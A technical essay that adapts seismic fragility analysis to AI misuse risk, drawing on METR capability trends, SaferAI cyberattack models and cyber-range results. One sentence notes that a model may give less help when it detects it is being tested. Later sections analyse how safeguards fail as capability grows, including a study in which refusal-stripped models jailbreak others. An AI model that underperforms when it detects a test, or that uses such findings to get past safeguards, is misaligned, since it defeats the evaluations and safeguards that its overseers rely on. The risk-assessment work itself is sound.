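A 320-minute horizon grows to 43 hours in a year if it doubles every four months, and to 17.5 hours if it doubles every seven. The success probability for the same step would be 89% in the first case and 54% in the second. A forecaster who considers the two growth rates equally likely gets an average of 72%, but the year happens only once, so either 89% or 54% of attempts would be expected to succeed, depending on which growth rate is right. By the end of the year, the forecaster will have a much better idea of which one that is.

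Forecasts of advanced AI can also change without any change in the models. After METR reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had accelerated, several forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought they should have made many of these changes months before. Seismologists also revise their estimates, but they are estimating the actual rate of earthquakes.

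The spread of capability across actual misuse attempts does give a frequency. If people make $\nu$ attempts a year, and $w(c)$ describes how those attempts are distributed over capability levels, then

$$\lambda = \nu\int_0^\infty F(c)\,w(c)\,dc$$

The counterpart of the hazard curve is $H(c) = \nu\,P(C > c)$, the yearly number of attempts that use a capability above $c$. Suppose people attempt the step 1,000 times a year, 70% of the time with a two-hour model, 25% with an eight-hour model and 5% with a 32-hour model. They would complete it about 92 times a year, and 40 of those successes would come from the 50 attempts with the 32-hour model. To get a frequency of harm, $F$ has to be the probability of completing the whole route, not just one step.

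Multiplying the other two integrals by $\nu$ would also give the correct expected number of successes. But if everyone uses the same model, all the attempts share its true capability. A thousand attempts with Opus 4.5 would give a little over 100 expected successes, while the actual rate might be 15 or 370 per thousand. According to the IAEA, seismologists report a median, a mean and several percentiles of the hazard curve to show how uncertain the frequency is. Uncertainty from measurement error and forecasts should be reported the same way, as uncertainty about $\lambda$.

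An analyst also has to decide what counts as one attempt. Iervolino's description covers main shocks, but aftershocks come in clusters. Requests to a model also cluster, since a person whose first request fails will probably reword it. It seems best to count each campaign by one attacker as one attempt and include the retries in $F$.

Murray and colleagues already use a rate of this kind, multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes per year, the probability of success and the harm per success. They have no catalogue of past attempts comparable to an earthquake record, and they consider incident reports involving AI too scarce for robust statistics. A developer can examine the requests on its own service, but it can't see what people do with published weights. Both $\nu$ and $w$ therefore depend largely on expert judgement.

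### How quickly the load rises

When capability grows steadily, a fragility curve over capability becomes a curve over dates. If the best available horizon doubles every $D$ months and reaches the median of a harm step at date $t_m$, an attacker with the best model succeeds with probability

$$F(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{(t - t_m)\ln 2}{\beta D}\right)$$

Going from 10% to 90% takes $2.56\,\beta D/\ln 2$, or about $3.7\,\beta D$. With $\beta = 0.8$, this is almost three doublings, which take about 12 months if $D$ is four months and 21 if it is seven. The same conversion applies to a safeguard whose failure probability rises with capability.

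An estimate made early in this period soon goes out of date. With a four-month doubling, a probability of 10% becomes 14% after one month and 26% after three. The average over the 12 months is 50%, so an analyst who assumed 10% throughout would underestimate the number of successes by a factor of five, provided that attackers always use the newest models and the number of attempts stays constant.

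METR's doubling times vary mainly with the period they cover. A later correction to its data barely changed the estimate for models since 2023, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot, but METR's own figure for that plot was seven months. The four-month figure probably describes only the more recent models.

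| Source and date | Models covered | Doubling time | From 10% to 90% at $\beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original estimate of March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 21 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 13 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 9 months |
| Metavert, October 2026, after METR's correction | Since 2023 | 129 days (104–158) | 13 months |
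| Newsroom America, November 2026 | Not stated | 4 months | 12 months |

The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the two estimates used mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take.

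Growth may have accelerated since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a review of the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of four months would fall to two, and the harm step would go from 10% to 90% in half a year.

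That condition is very uncertain. The estimate concerns well-defined tasks, and METR acknowledged that the estimate might exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much".

On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that it adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Harm steps that depend on judgement may therefore become easier much more slowly than the table suggests.

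Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trends also overstate progress on real work. He points out that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete inside the company with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Some of the data are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that between March and October success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

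A rough calculation from these four percentages suggests that both sides could be right. Placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint and fitting the lognormal curve gives a 50% horizon that doubled about every four and a half months and an 80% horizon that doubled about every nine. The 80% horizon grew more slowly because the curve became flatter, with its spread rising from about 1.8 in March to 2.4 in October. This calculation uses only two groups of tasks, and the 80% horizon lies far outside both. Still, analysts need to know the spread as much as the growth rate, because if the spread $\beta$ were 2 instead of 0.8, going from 10% to 90% would take two and a half years even with a four-month doubling.

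### Fresh chances and lasting flaws

The Poisson calculation can still apply under a rising load if the analyst lets $\nu$ and $w$ change over time and adds up the resulting rate over the period. Independence is harder to justify, because many attempts may meet the same weakness.

Suppose testers find that 1% of harmful requests get through a safeguard. If each request has a fresh 1% chance, then among 300 attempts the probability of at least one failure is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, about 95%. But the 1% could also be the testers' belief that the safeguard has a flaw which lets everything through. The flaw is either there or not, and if it isn't, making 300 attempts won't create it. The general formula is

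$$P_n = 1 - E\left[(1-p)^n\right]$$

where $p$ is the failure probability per attempt, $n$ is the number of attempts and $E$ is the average over what $p$ might be. Three cases with the same average of 1% give very different results:

| What the 1% means | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh 1% chance in every attempt | 1% | 9.6% | 95% |
| A 5% chance of a flaw that lets one attempt in five through | 1% | 4.5% | 5% |
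| A 1% chance of a flaw that lets every attempt through | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In every row, the expected number of failures in 300 attempts is three. A company concerned about total losses from many small frauds could use that average without knowing which row applies. But the row matters greatly when a harm is so serious that even one case would be a disaster. The lasting flaw is less likely to cause any failure, but if it exists, all 300 attempts get through.

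Engineers have the same problem with buildings. *On the ergodicity assumption in Performance-Based Engineering* (Beck, 2022) explains that uncertainties in the structural model persist from one earthquake to the next, so including them in a failure rate violates the Poisson assumption of independence. Earlier studies found the error negligible when the yearly probability of collapse is small, but it could be significant over a building's lifetime. The component in the first worked example would fail about once in 62,000 years, so the error hardly matters over a 60-year life. But a safeguard may face hundreds or thousands of misuse attempts, and the error can then dominate the estimate.

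The remedy is again to change the order of averaging. Beck's lecture *The Ergodicity Assumption in Performance-Based Engineering* (2024) recommends drawing one possible set of properties for the building and subjecting that building to the whole collection of ground motions before drawing the next set. For a safeguard, the analyst would draw one possible state of its flaws, run all the attempts against it, and then average over the possible states.

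AI models show both kinds of chance when they attempt tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every try had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of ten tries would almost certainly succeed. With METR's split, and a 50% chance per try on the mixed tasks, ten tries would produce a success on only about two-thirds of the tasks. An attacker therefore gains little from retrying a step the model can't do.

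Which row fits a safeguard depends on how it works:

- A model's own refusals are partly fresh draws, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and may answer a request they refused a moment earlier. A wording that reliably defeats the refusal training is a lasting flaw.
- A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so repeating a blocked request achieves nothing. New wordings are new draws, while a language or code that the classifier can't read is a lasting flaw.
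- Account checks involve fresh draws when a reviewer judges each forged document separately. A loophole in the rules lets in everyone who knows about it.

These assignments are a judgement about mechanisms, which testers could check by sending each harmful request many times. Sending 300 different requests once each may not distinguish the rows of the table, because it can produce the same 1% in all of them.

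Widening access raises $\nu$. If each attempt is a fresh chance, this makes a first failure more likely. Wider access doesn't make a lasting flaw more likely to exist, but more people look for it and they can share what they find. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider whether AI would attract less skilled attackers and let each attacker try more often. They would expect more people to try when success becomes more likely, but they don't model this link. If a better model raised the success rate from 10% to 50% and also doubled the number of attempts, the frequency of harm would rise tenfold.

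### A new snapshot for each release

The simplest way to deal with rising capability is to assess one model at a time. Murray and colleagues use a static model with a one-year horizon, which they defend as pragmatic because data are scarce. A model's weights don't improve after release, so its load is far steadier than that of the frontier. When a more capable model comes out, the analyst makes a new estimate but needn't start again, because Murray and colleagues ask their experts about several capability levels in advance and interpolate between the answers.

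The formula for the snapshot is $\lambda_m = \nu_m F(c_m)$, where $\nu_m$ is the yearly number of attempts with model $m$ and $c_m$ is its capability in attackers' hands. Adding up $\lambda_m over all available models, including older ones, gives the total failure frequency. To estimate what a new release adds, the analyst has to subtract the attempts people would otherwise have made with another model.

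Even for a single model, the snapshot can go out of date. Attackers may build better tools, which raises $c_m$, or someone may publish a bypass that makes previously failing attempts succeed. The developer may open a restricted model to the public, which suddenly raises $\nu_m$. Any of these changes, or a repair to the safeguard, calls for a new assessment before the next release.

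## How does an attacker's success at each step change with capability?

When an attacker gets into a company's network, the company's defences have failed. Each step towards harm has a barrier like this, so the curve of the attacker's chance of success against AI capability can serve as the barrier's fragility curve. More capable AI should make success more likely, just as stronger shaking makes a pump more likely to break.

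The two curves differ in shape, though. A pump won't break from shaking if the ground is still, whereas many attackers succeed without any AI. At the other end, some barriers may hold however capable the model is, such as a backup that isn't connected to any network. A success curve therefore needs a floor and a ceiling:

$$F(c) = p_0 + (p_1 - p_0)\,\Phi\left(\frac{c - c_m}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the success probability without AI, $p_1$ is the highest probability that any AI model could produce, and $c_m$ is the capability at which attackers get half of the possible gain. If capability is measured in hours, $c$ is the logarithm of that number. The median capacity in its usual sense may not exist. For example, if attackers already succeed 60% of the time without AI, no level of capability gives them a 50% chance. Only the rise above $p_0$, which researchers call uplift, is due to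 the AI model.

Each curve also has to describe one type of attacker, or it may show success falling as capability rises. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, assume that AI leads less skilled attackers to target well-defended organisations. In their example, these newcomers add 5% to the number of attempts and succeed 1% of the time, compared with 20% for existing attackers. The average success rate falls from 20% to 19%, even though no attacker has become less able.

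### A curve for one step

In a pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried to estimate the curve for a single step (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, March 2025). In their scenario, a criminal group has already deceived an employee of a large company and now has to create and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

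The researchers measured capability with Cybench, which records how long the fastest human team took to solve each of its 40 hacking challenges. They picked five challenges, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed if that was the hardest challenge its model could solve. The experts had 15 minutes per challenge to read the material, estimate the likelihood, discuss it and revise their estimates. Seven of the 20 people invited stayed to the end, and the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

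The experts estimated that the models of the time would raise the group's chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest challenges would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Much of the spread in that second range comes from a disagreement between the two groups the researchers had divided the experts into. For the fourth challenge, which had taken people about four hours, the final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group and 33% and 33% in the other. The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second group thought real malware development is much messier than an isolated puzzle.

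The average curve runs between these two opinions and represents neither. In seismic terms, the disagreement belongs to $\beta_U$, the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Asking more experts might not reduce it, because the experts disagree about whether the benchmark measures the right thing, so the researchers recommend uplift studies.

The experts' individual estimates didn't always rise with difficulty either. Two of the three experts in the more worried group gave a lower probability for the two-hour challenge than for the 42-minute one. One explained that the longer challenge was more tedious and less informative about useful skills. Human solving time is therefore an imperfect measure of load, even within one benchmark. Some participants also reported a bias in the other direction, because the challenges came in order of solving time and they felt inclined to raise their estimate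 each time.

### Nine attacks divided into stages

In December 2025, SaferAI extended the approach from one step to whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, which range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a leading state agency stealing weapons designs. The others include data theft, ransomware and sabotage of electricity utilities.

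The analysts broke down an attack's probability of success into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers try to achieve into 14 categories called tactics. A tactic became a stage in a scenario only if failing at it would stop the attack. An attack never starts if the preparations fail, so the analysts sometimes set the success rate of preparation to 100% and accounted for these failures by lowering the number of attempts.

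They considered drawing a detailed tree of routes through a typical network, but thought that no single network was representative and that experts would have to estimate too many probabilities. The drawback of the simpler model is that an attacker may need to move between machines several times, and experts have to cover all of these moves with one number.

A Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which probabilities depend on which, links the stages to AI capability. It has two starting points, or root nodes: the hardest task a model can solve on Cybench and the hardest it can solve on BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. Each stage depends on one of these benchmarks and on success at the stage before it:

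$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B_i)$$

Here $s_i$ means success at stage $i$, and $B_i$ is the model's level on the benchmark chosen for that stage. An attacker must pass every earlier stage to reach stage $i$, so we only need to condition on success at the stage just before. With the benchmark levels fixed, the calculation is the same as the seismic procedure of reading each component's failure probability at one level of shaking and then combining them.

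An analyst can set the root nodes to one model's level, or spread the probability over several levels to represent a mixture of models. The second option corresponds to the capability distribution. If there are two benchmarks, it needs their joint distribution.

The experts' questions assumed a model that can solve every BountyBench task up to a certain difficulty rank. OpenAI's o3 model, running in the company's Codex coding tool, did not fit that pattern. It solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The analysts therefore added up those ranks and found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than that total. This put the model at rank 14. An error in this estimate would shift the model along the capability axis of every curve that uses BountyBench.

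Attackers in all nine scenarios have full use of the model's dangerous capabilities, either because they got past its safeguards or because they run an openly available model. Murray and colleagues could have multiplied the result by the probability of getting this access, but they left that factor out because people could still get past the safeguards of leading models. Leaving it out keeps the curves for harm steps separate from those for safeguards, which need their own evidence.

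They also left out improvements in defence. As models improve, defenders can use them to find and repair weaknesses, so an attacker with a given capability may succeed less often next year than now. A curve for a harm step therefore probably needs a date, whereas a plant's fragility curve can stay in use until somebody alters the plant.

### What the experts estimated

Human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten quantities at each of five difficulty levels. A set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and made a second round of estimates.

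We can learn more about the shapes of the curves from the reasons than from the total. The table gives the success rate without AI, how the experts' estimates changed as the benchmark tasks became harder, and what might prevent further gains. The last column combines points from the human experts and the simulated experts described below.

| Stage | Success without AI | Change with harder tasks | What may limit it |
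|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | Flat, then a jump, then flat | Defences that the benchmark doesn't include |
| Running malicious code | 50% | Fairly smooth rise | Security tools and settings specific to the target |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | Slight rise, with wide disagreement on hard tasks | Well-configured and updated systems |
| Reaching other machines | 65% | Wide disagreement | Separation between parts of the network |
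| Encrypting the data | 80% | Flat, then a sharp rise | Backups and detection software |
| Getting the victim to pay | About 30% | Strong disagreement | The victim's finances and policies |

Getting into the network has the steepest curve, with a small $\beta$. The experts expected little help from models that solve only the easier tasks, but a great deal from models that can exploit the kind of weakness that lets an attacker in. Running malicious code has a larger $\beta$, partly because AI would help weaker groups before stronger ones.

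Multiplying the six baselines gives a 3.3% chance that an attack succeeds without AI. This leaves out a few stages with baselines of at least 85%, for which SaferAI didn't ask for estimates. If AI raised the first five stages to 100% and left the payment rate unchanged, the chance would be 30%, about nine times as high. Improving only one stage has much less effect. For example, raising the first from 60% to 100% would increase the overall chance by two-thirds.

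For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used simulated experts. It asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the same kind of estimates in each of five professional roles, such as a specialist in network defence. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' stage probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Overall, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk, more than ten times larger in some comparisons.

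That is mildly encouraging for the step curves, which need only the probabilities. But the comparison covers a single scenario, and the nine experts could be wrong.

The estimated total risk rose steadily with task difficulty when humans made the estimates, but the simulated experts sometimes gave a lower value for a harder task, even though their instructions said that the model could also solve every easier task. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have considered how relevant a task was to the stage, or judged its difficulty better than SaferAI's ranking did. The human experts, they suggest, saw all the tasks together and may have felt that their answers ought to rise. Anyone who wants to use the simulated estimates as fragility curves would first have to smooth out the dips.

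Modeled total risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason is that the simulated experts thought current tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. The other is statistical. The baseline estimates had long upper tails, while the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges, which lowered the mean.

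Suppose a lognormal baseline has a median of 1 and a spread of 1, which makes its mean 1.65. If the estimate with AI has a median of 1.2 and a spread of 0.3, its mean is 1.26. The median is 20% higher than the baseline's, but the mean is 24% lower. Some of the apparent reductions in risk may therefore come from the simulated experts' overconfidence. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

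### Multiplied estimates and measured attacks

Anterola and colleagues developed a similar risk model in July 2026 to compare the danger thresholds of different AI companies. For cyberattacks, they add up the expected harm from ten kinds of attack. They multiply the probabilities of the stages to get the probability that an attack succeeds, and acknowledge that this ignores correlation between stages. Conditioning every stage on a benchmark level, as SaferAI does, captures part of that correlation.

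Most of the inputs are illustrative assumptions, but the success rate for attacks on larger companies comes from a measurement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a cyber range, which is a practice network built for attacks. The table shows the results collected for its 32-step corporate scenario. OpenAI reported the figure for GPT-5.5, and the last column is an exact 95% confidence interval calculated from the number of runs.

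| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete runs | Interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

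GPT-4o had a budget of 10 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), a tenth of what the other models had. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

The average number of steps completed rises far more smoothly than the number of complete runs, as expected for a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, completing 20% of runs would require a 95.1% success rate per step, and completing 60% would require 98.4%. A small improvement in per-step reliability can therefore triple the number of successful attacks. Because the curve for a long chain is steeper than the curves for its steps, a model may complete no attacks in testing shortly before its successor completes many.

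The steps probably aren't equally hard. If they were, a model that averaged 16 completed steps would complete about 22% of its runs, but Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten. That could be bad luck, which would happen about 9% of the time, but the evaluators also identified moving between machines and getting data out as bottlenecks. The figures for Mythos Preview are also hard to reconcile. If it completed six runs and averaged 22 steps, its four failed runs averaged only seven steps. The 22-step average may come from an earlier evaluation, in which it completed three of ten runs.

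Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate by multiplying stage probabilities, and got 8.4%, a seventh of the measured 60%. They leave the difference as an open question. It may be partly because several of their stage values match SaferAI's baselines for ransomware groups without AI, so that the 8.4% describes criminals working without a model. The estimate also includes a 60% chance of getting into the network, whereas the range gives the model a fixed way in. Without that stage the product is 14%, which reduces the gap to about a factor of four. The remaining gap could come from the model's help, or from the range being easier to attack than a real network.

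### From the range to a real company

A completion rate on the range differs from the probability that a real attack succeeds. An attacker targeting a real company must also find a way in, and usually wants money, so success depends partly on the victim's decisions. The range also allows ten attempts without consequences, whereas a real company may notice the first failed attempt and close the gap. Several of SaferAI's experts warned that trial and error can set off alarms.

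The curve is also wider for a randomly chosen company than for the range, because companies' networks differ in difficulty. Ten runs on one network show how much the model's performance varies, but not how much networks differ. If the curve on the range has a spread of $\beta$ and the difficulty of companies' networks has a standard deviation of $\tau$ on the same scale, the curve for a randomly chosen company has a spread of $\sqrt{\beta^2 + \tau^2}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.8$, the spread is 0.94, almost twice the spread on the range. Badly protected companies would become vulnerable well before a model could complete the range, and well-protected ones long after. Evaluators could estimate $\tau$ by testing the same models on several networks of different kinds.

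The completion rate also has a limited effect on the total. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year with six complete runs out of ten, $55.9 billion with two, and $49.9 billion with none. Nearly three-quarters of the highest estimate comes from mass fraud and simpler malware and ransomware, for which the researchers assumed the success rates.

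### Steps that may hardly respond

Money limits some attacks more than skill does. SaferAI's experts pointed out that a criminal needs a reputation, and may have to pay a deposit, to join an established ransomware group. A model can't easily supply either, though some experts thought new attackers might work alone. The size of a ransom depends mainly on what the victim can afford. For steps like these, $p_1$ is close to $p_0$, and the curve is nearly flat.

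AI can affect a step even when the curve is flat. If a model does in an hour what used to take a week, an attacker who would have succeeded anyway can make more attempts. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), whose work Murray and colleagues summarise, therefore measured how much AI reduces the cost of the most expensive steps. In SaferAI's models, faster work instead raises the number of attempts, and the experts disagreed about how many more attacks criminals would risk.

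Physical work probably limits biological attacks more. Anterola and colleagues divide these attacks into six stages and find that planning depends mostly on information, while obtaining materials, producing a weapon and delivering it depend largely on physical resources and hands-on skill. Test results follow the same division. Models have reached the maximum score on some written planning tests, but leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 22% for human experts.

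Results are much less clear when people use a model to plan the whole process. In trials by Anthropic, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores for written protocols by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and the published figures have no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. A model may also give less help if it detects that it is being tested. Even an accurate measure of how much the protocols improved wouldn't show how many people could carry them out.

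A stage can limit the success of the whole attack if its success rate doesn't rise with model capability. If attackers complete a physical stage 5% of the time whatever model they use, the attack can't succeed more than 5% of the time. But Anterola and colleagues note that some stages can be completed by any of several routes. With three independent routes at 5% each, the limit rises to about 14%.

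The ceiling $p_1$ may also rise over time, even for a model whose capability hasn't changed. Software that designs biological molecules and laboratories that run experiments automatically could let a model direct work that people now do by hand.

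## Do misuse safeguards fail more often as capability rises?

Stronger shaking makes every component in a nuclear plant more likely to fail. With AI, "more capability" could mean a better model behind the safeguard or better tools for attacking it. These changes can move the failure rate in opposite directions, so a safeguard may not have a single fragility curve for capability.

### How capability acts on each safeguard

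What matters for the slope of a fragility curve is whether a safeguard improves when the model does.

Account checks don't fail more often as the model they guard becomes more capable. A check on an identity document works the same way whatever the model, so its fragility curve is flat against that model's capability. The curve rises with the capability of attackers' own tools, which may help them forge the document.

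A rate limit, which caps the number of requests a user can make, can stop working as models improve, even if no one circumvents it. Suppose the limit is 100 requests a day, and a harmful project needs 400 answers from an old model but only 40 from its successor. The limit spreads the project over four days with the old model but doesn't delay it with the new one.

A model's own refusals should become more reliable as capability rises, if its training directs that capability towards safety, because a more capable model is better at working out what a user wants and at following its guidelines. Among very weak models, failures may instead rise with capability, since the weakest often don't know enough to give a harmful answer.

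Longer reasoning before an answer is also a form of capability, and it has mixed effects on safeguards. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made several open models harder to attack, but consistently made them easier to attack when attackers had access to the intermediate reasoning.

Many developers also use separately trained classifiers. A developer that retrains its classifier for every release may keep the failure rate steady or reduce it. An old classifier paired with a new model will probably fail more often, because the model may be able to parse requests that the classifier can't. The slope of this curve therefore depends on the developer's maintenance as well as the technology.

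| Safeguard | If the guarded model improves | If attackers' tools improve |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | No change | More failures |
| Rate limits | Less protection, since each answer helps more | Less protection, since attackers need fewer answers |
| Old filter or classifier | More failures | More failures |
| Classifier retrained for each release | No change or fewer failures | More failures until the next update |
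| The model's own refusals | Fewer failures, if safety training keeps up | More failures |

The table is mostly reasoning from mechanisms. The best measurements concern refusals.

### The nearest thing to a measured curve

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from 22 open language models and had the modified models attack 29 target models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This gave more than 600 pairs of attacker and target.

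Each attacker used up to four automated methods to try to get answers to 50 harmful requests from a standard test set. It had up to 25 attempts per request, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each attacker-target pair, the researchers kept the success rate of the best method. The result therefore measures how often a short campaign with retries succeeds.

They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from mathematics to law. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets gave way less often. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers concluded that it depends on the capability gap, which they defined as

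$$\delta = \ln\frac{m_a}{1-m_a} - \ln\frac{m_t}{1-m_t}$$

where $m_a$ and $m_t$ are the attacker's and the target's shares of correct answers. Each term is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Using log-odds means that a rise from 89% to 99% counts for much more than a rise from 20% to 30%.

For each target, they fitted a straight line to the log-odds of success. The median line for the targets, leaving out four models that fitted poorly, is

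$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

where $P$ is the attack success rate. If attacker and target are equally capable, $\delta$ is zero and $P$ is 31%. An even chance requires a gap of $0.79/1.73 = 0.46$, which means that the attacker's odds of a correct answer are about 1.6 times the target's.

This can be turned into a fragility curve in the seismic form. The logistic curve in the equation is very close to a normal one with 1.7 times the spread, so if $R$ is the ratio of the attacker's odds to the target's,

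$$F(R) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(R/1.58)}{0.98}\right)$$

The median capacity is an odds ratio of 1.58 and the spread is 0.98. The odds ratio has to grow about thirteenfold for the success rate to rise from 10% to 90%.

The table applies the equation to two attackers. One scores 62%, like the strongest attacker in the study. The other represents a human expert, to whom Panfilov and colleagues assign a score of 89.8%.

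| Target's score | Success of a 62% attacker | Success of an 89.8% attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68% | 98% |
| 62% | 31% | 89% |
| 80% | 9% | 64% |
| 90% | 2% | 30% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 11% |

Reading down a column shows the researchers' forecast that an attacker of fixed ability will succeed less and less often against new models. Reading across a row shows the danger for a model already in use, whose score stays the same while attackers get better tools. If the best attacking model's score rose from 62% to 80%, its success rate against a target scoring 80% would rise from 9% to 31%.

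If attackers always have a model as good as their target, their success rate is 31% at every level of capability, and a curve drawn against a single shared capability would be flat. Attackers who run open models are usually a little behind. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. A constant lag in log-odds would lower the success rate but leave the curve flat. With a gap of −0.5, for example, the success rate would be 16% at every level of capability.

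Harm could grow with capability even if the fragility curve is flat. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that more capable models lose less of their ability when attackers bypass their safeguards.

### What the fitted line leaves out

The researchers left four of Meta's early Llama models out of the median line: the three sizes of Llama 2 and the smaller Llama 3. These models resisted attacks much better than their test scores would predict, even when the attacker was far more capable. Panfilov and colleagues suspect their safety training was the cause. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing too much, sometimes including harmless requests, and the Llama 3 model seems to have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

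The outliers may be the most informative cases for a fragility analysis because they show how far safety work can move the curve, though leaving them out is reasonable when the aim is to describe a typical recent model. They also show that a safeguard can make a model less useful, a problem with no close seismic counterpart. A stronger anchor bolt doesn't usually make a pump work less well, but a safeguard can achieve a failure rate of zero by refusing everything. Any safeguard curve should therefore come with the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks.

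The median line also depends on the attack methods and the requests. More effective methods shifted the curve and made it steeper. Attackers succeeded more often on a second set of requests, chosen for being unambiguously harmful, but the curve had the same general shape. Each combination of methods and requests has its own curve, much as a tank has separate curves for sliding and buckling.

The low end of the line is poorly supported. Before fitting, the researchers replaced zero successes with half a success, which is 1% for 50 requests, so their data can't distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. At a gap of −3.5 the line predicts about 0.1%, but the paper reports only that observed rates beyond that point didn't exceed 20%. The difference would matter a great deal for a safeguard that faces thousands of attackers.

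MMLU-Pro probably isn't the best measure of attacking ability either. An attacker's success was more closely related to its scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that attacking a model may draw on the skills people use to persuade each other, and they call for benchmarks of persuasion. They also warn that someone could train a weak model specifically to attack other models, which would make it more dangerous than its general score implies.

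### Load against strength

Structural engineers have a standard way to handle two uncertain quantities. They describe the load on a structure and its strength by separate distributions, and calculate the probability that the load is greater. If the logarithms of load and strength are normal and independent, with means $\mu_L$ and $\mu_S$ and standard deviations $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_S$, the failure probability is

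$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_L-\mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_S^2}}\right)$$

A seismic fragility curve is the special case in which the load is known, so that $\sigma_L$ is zero.

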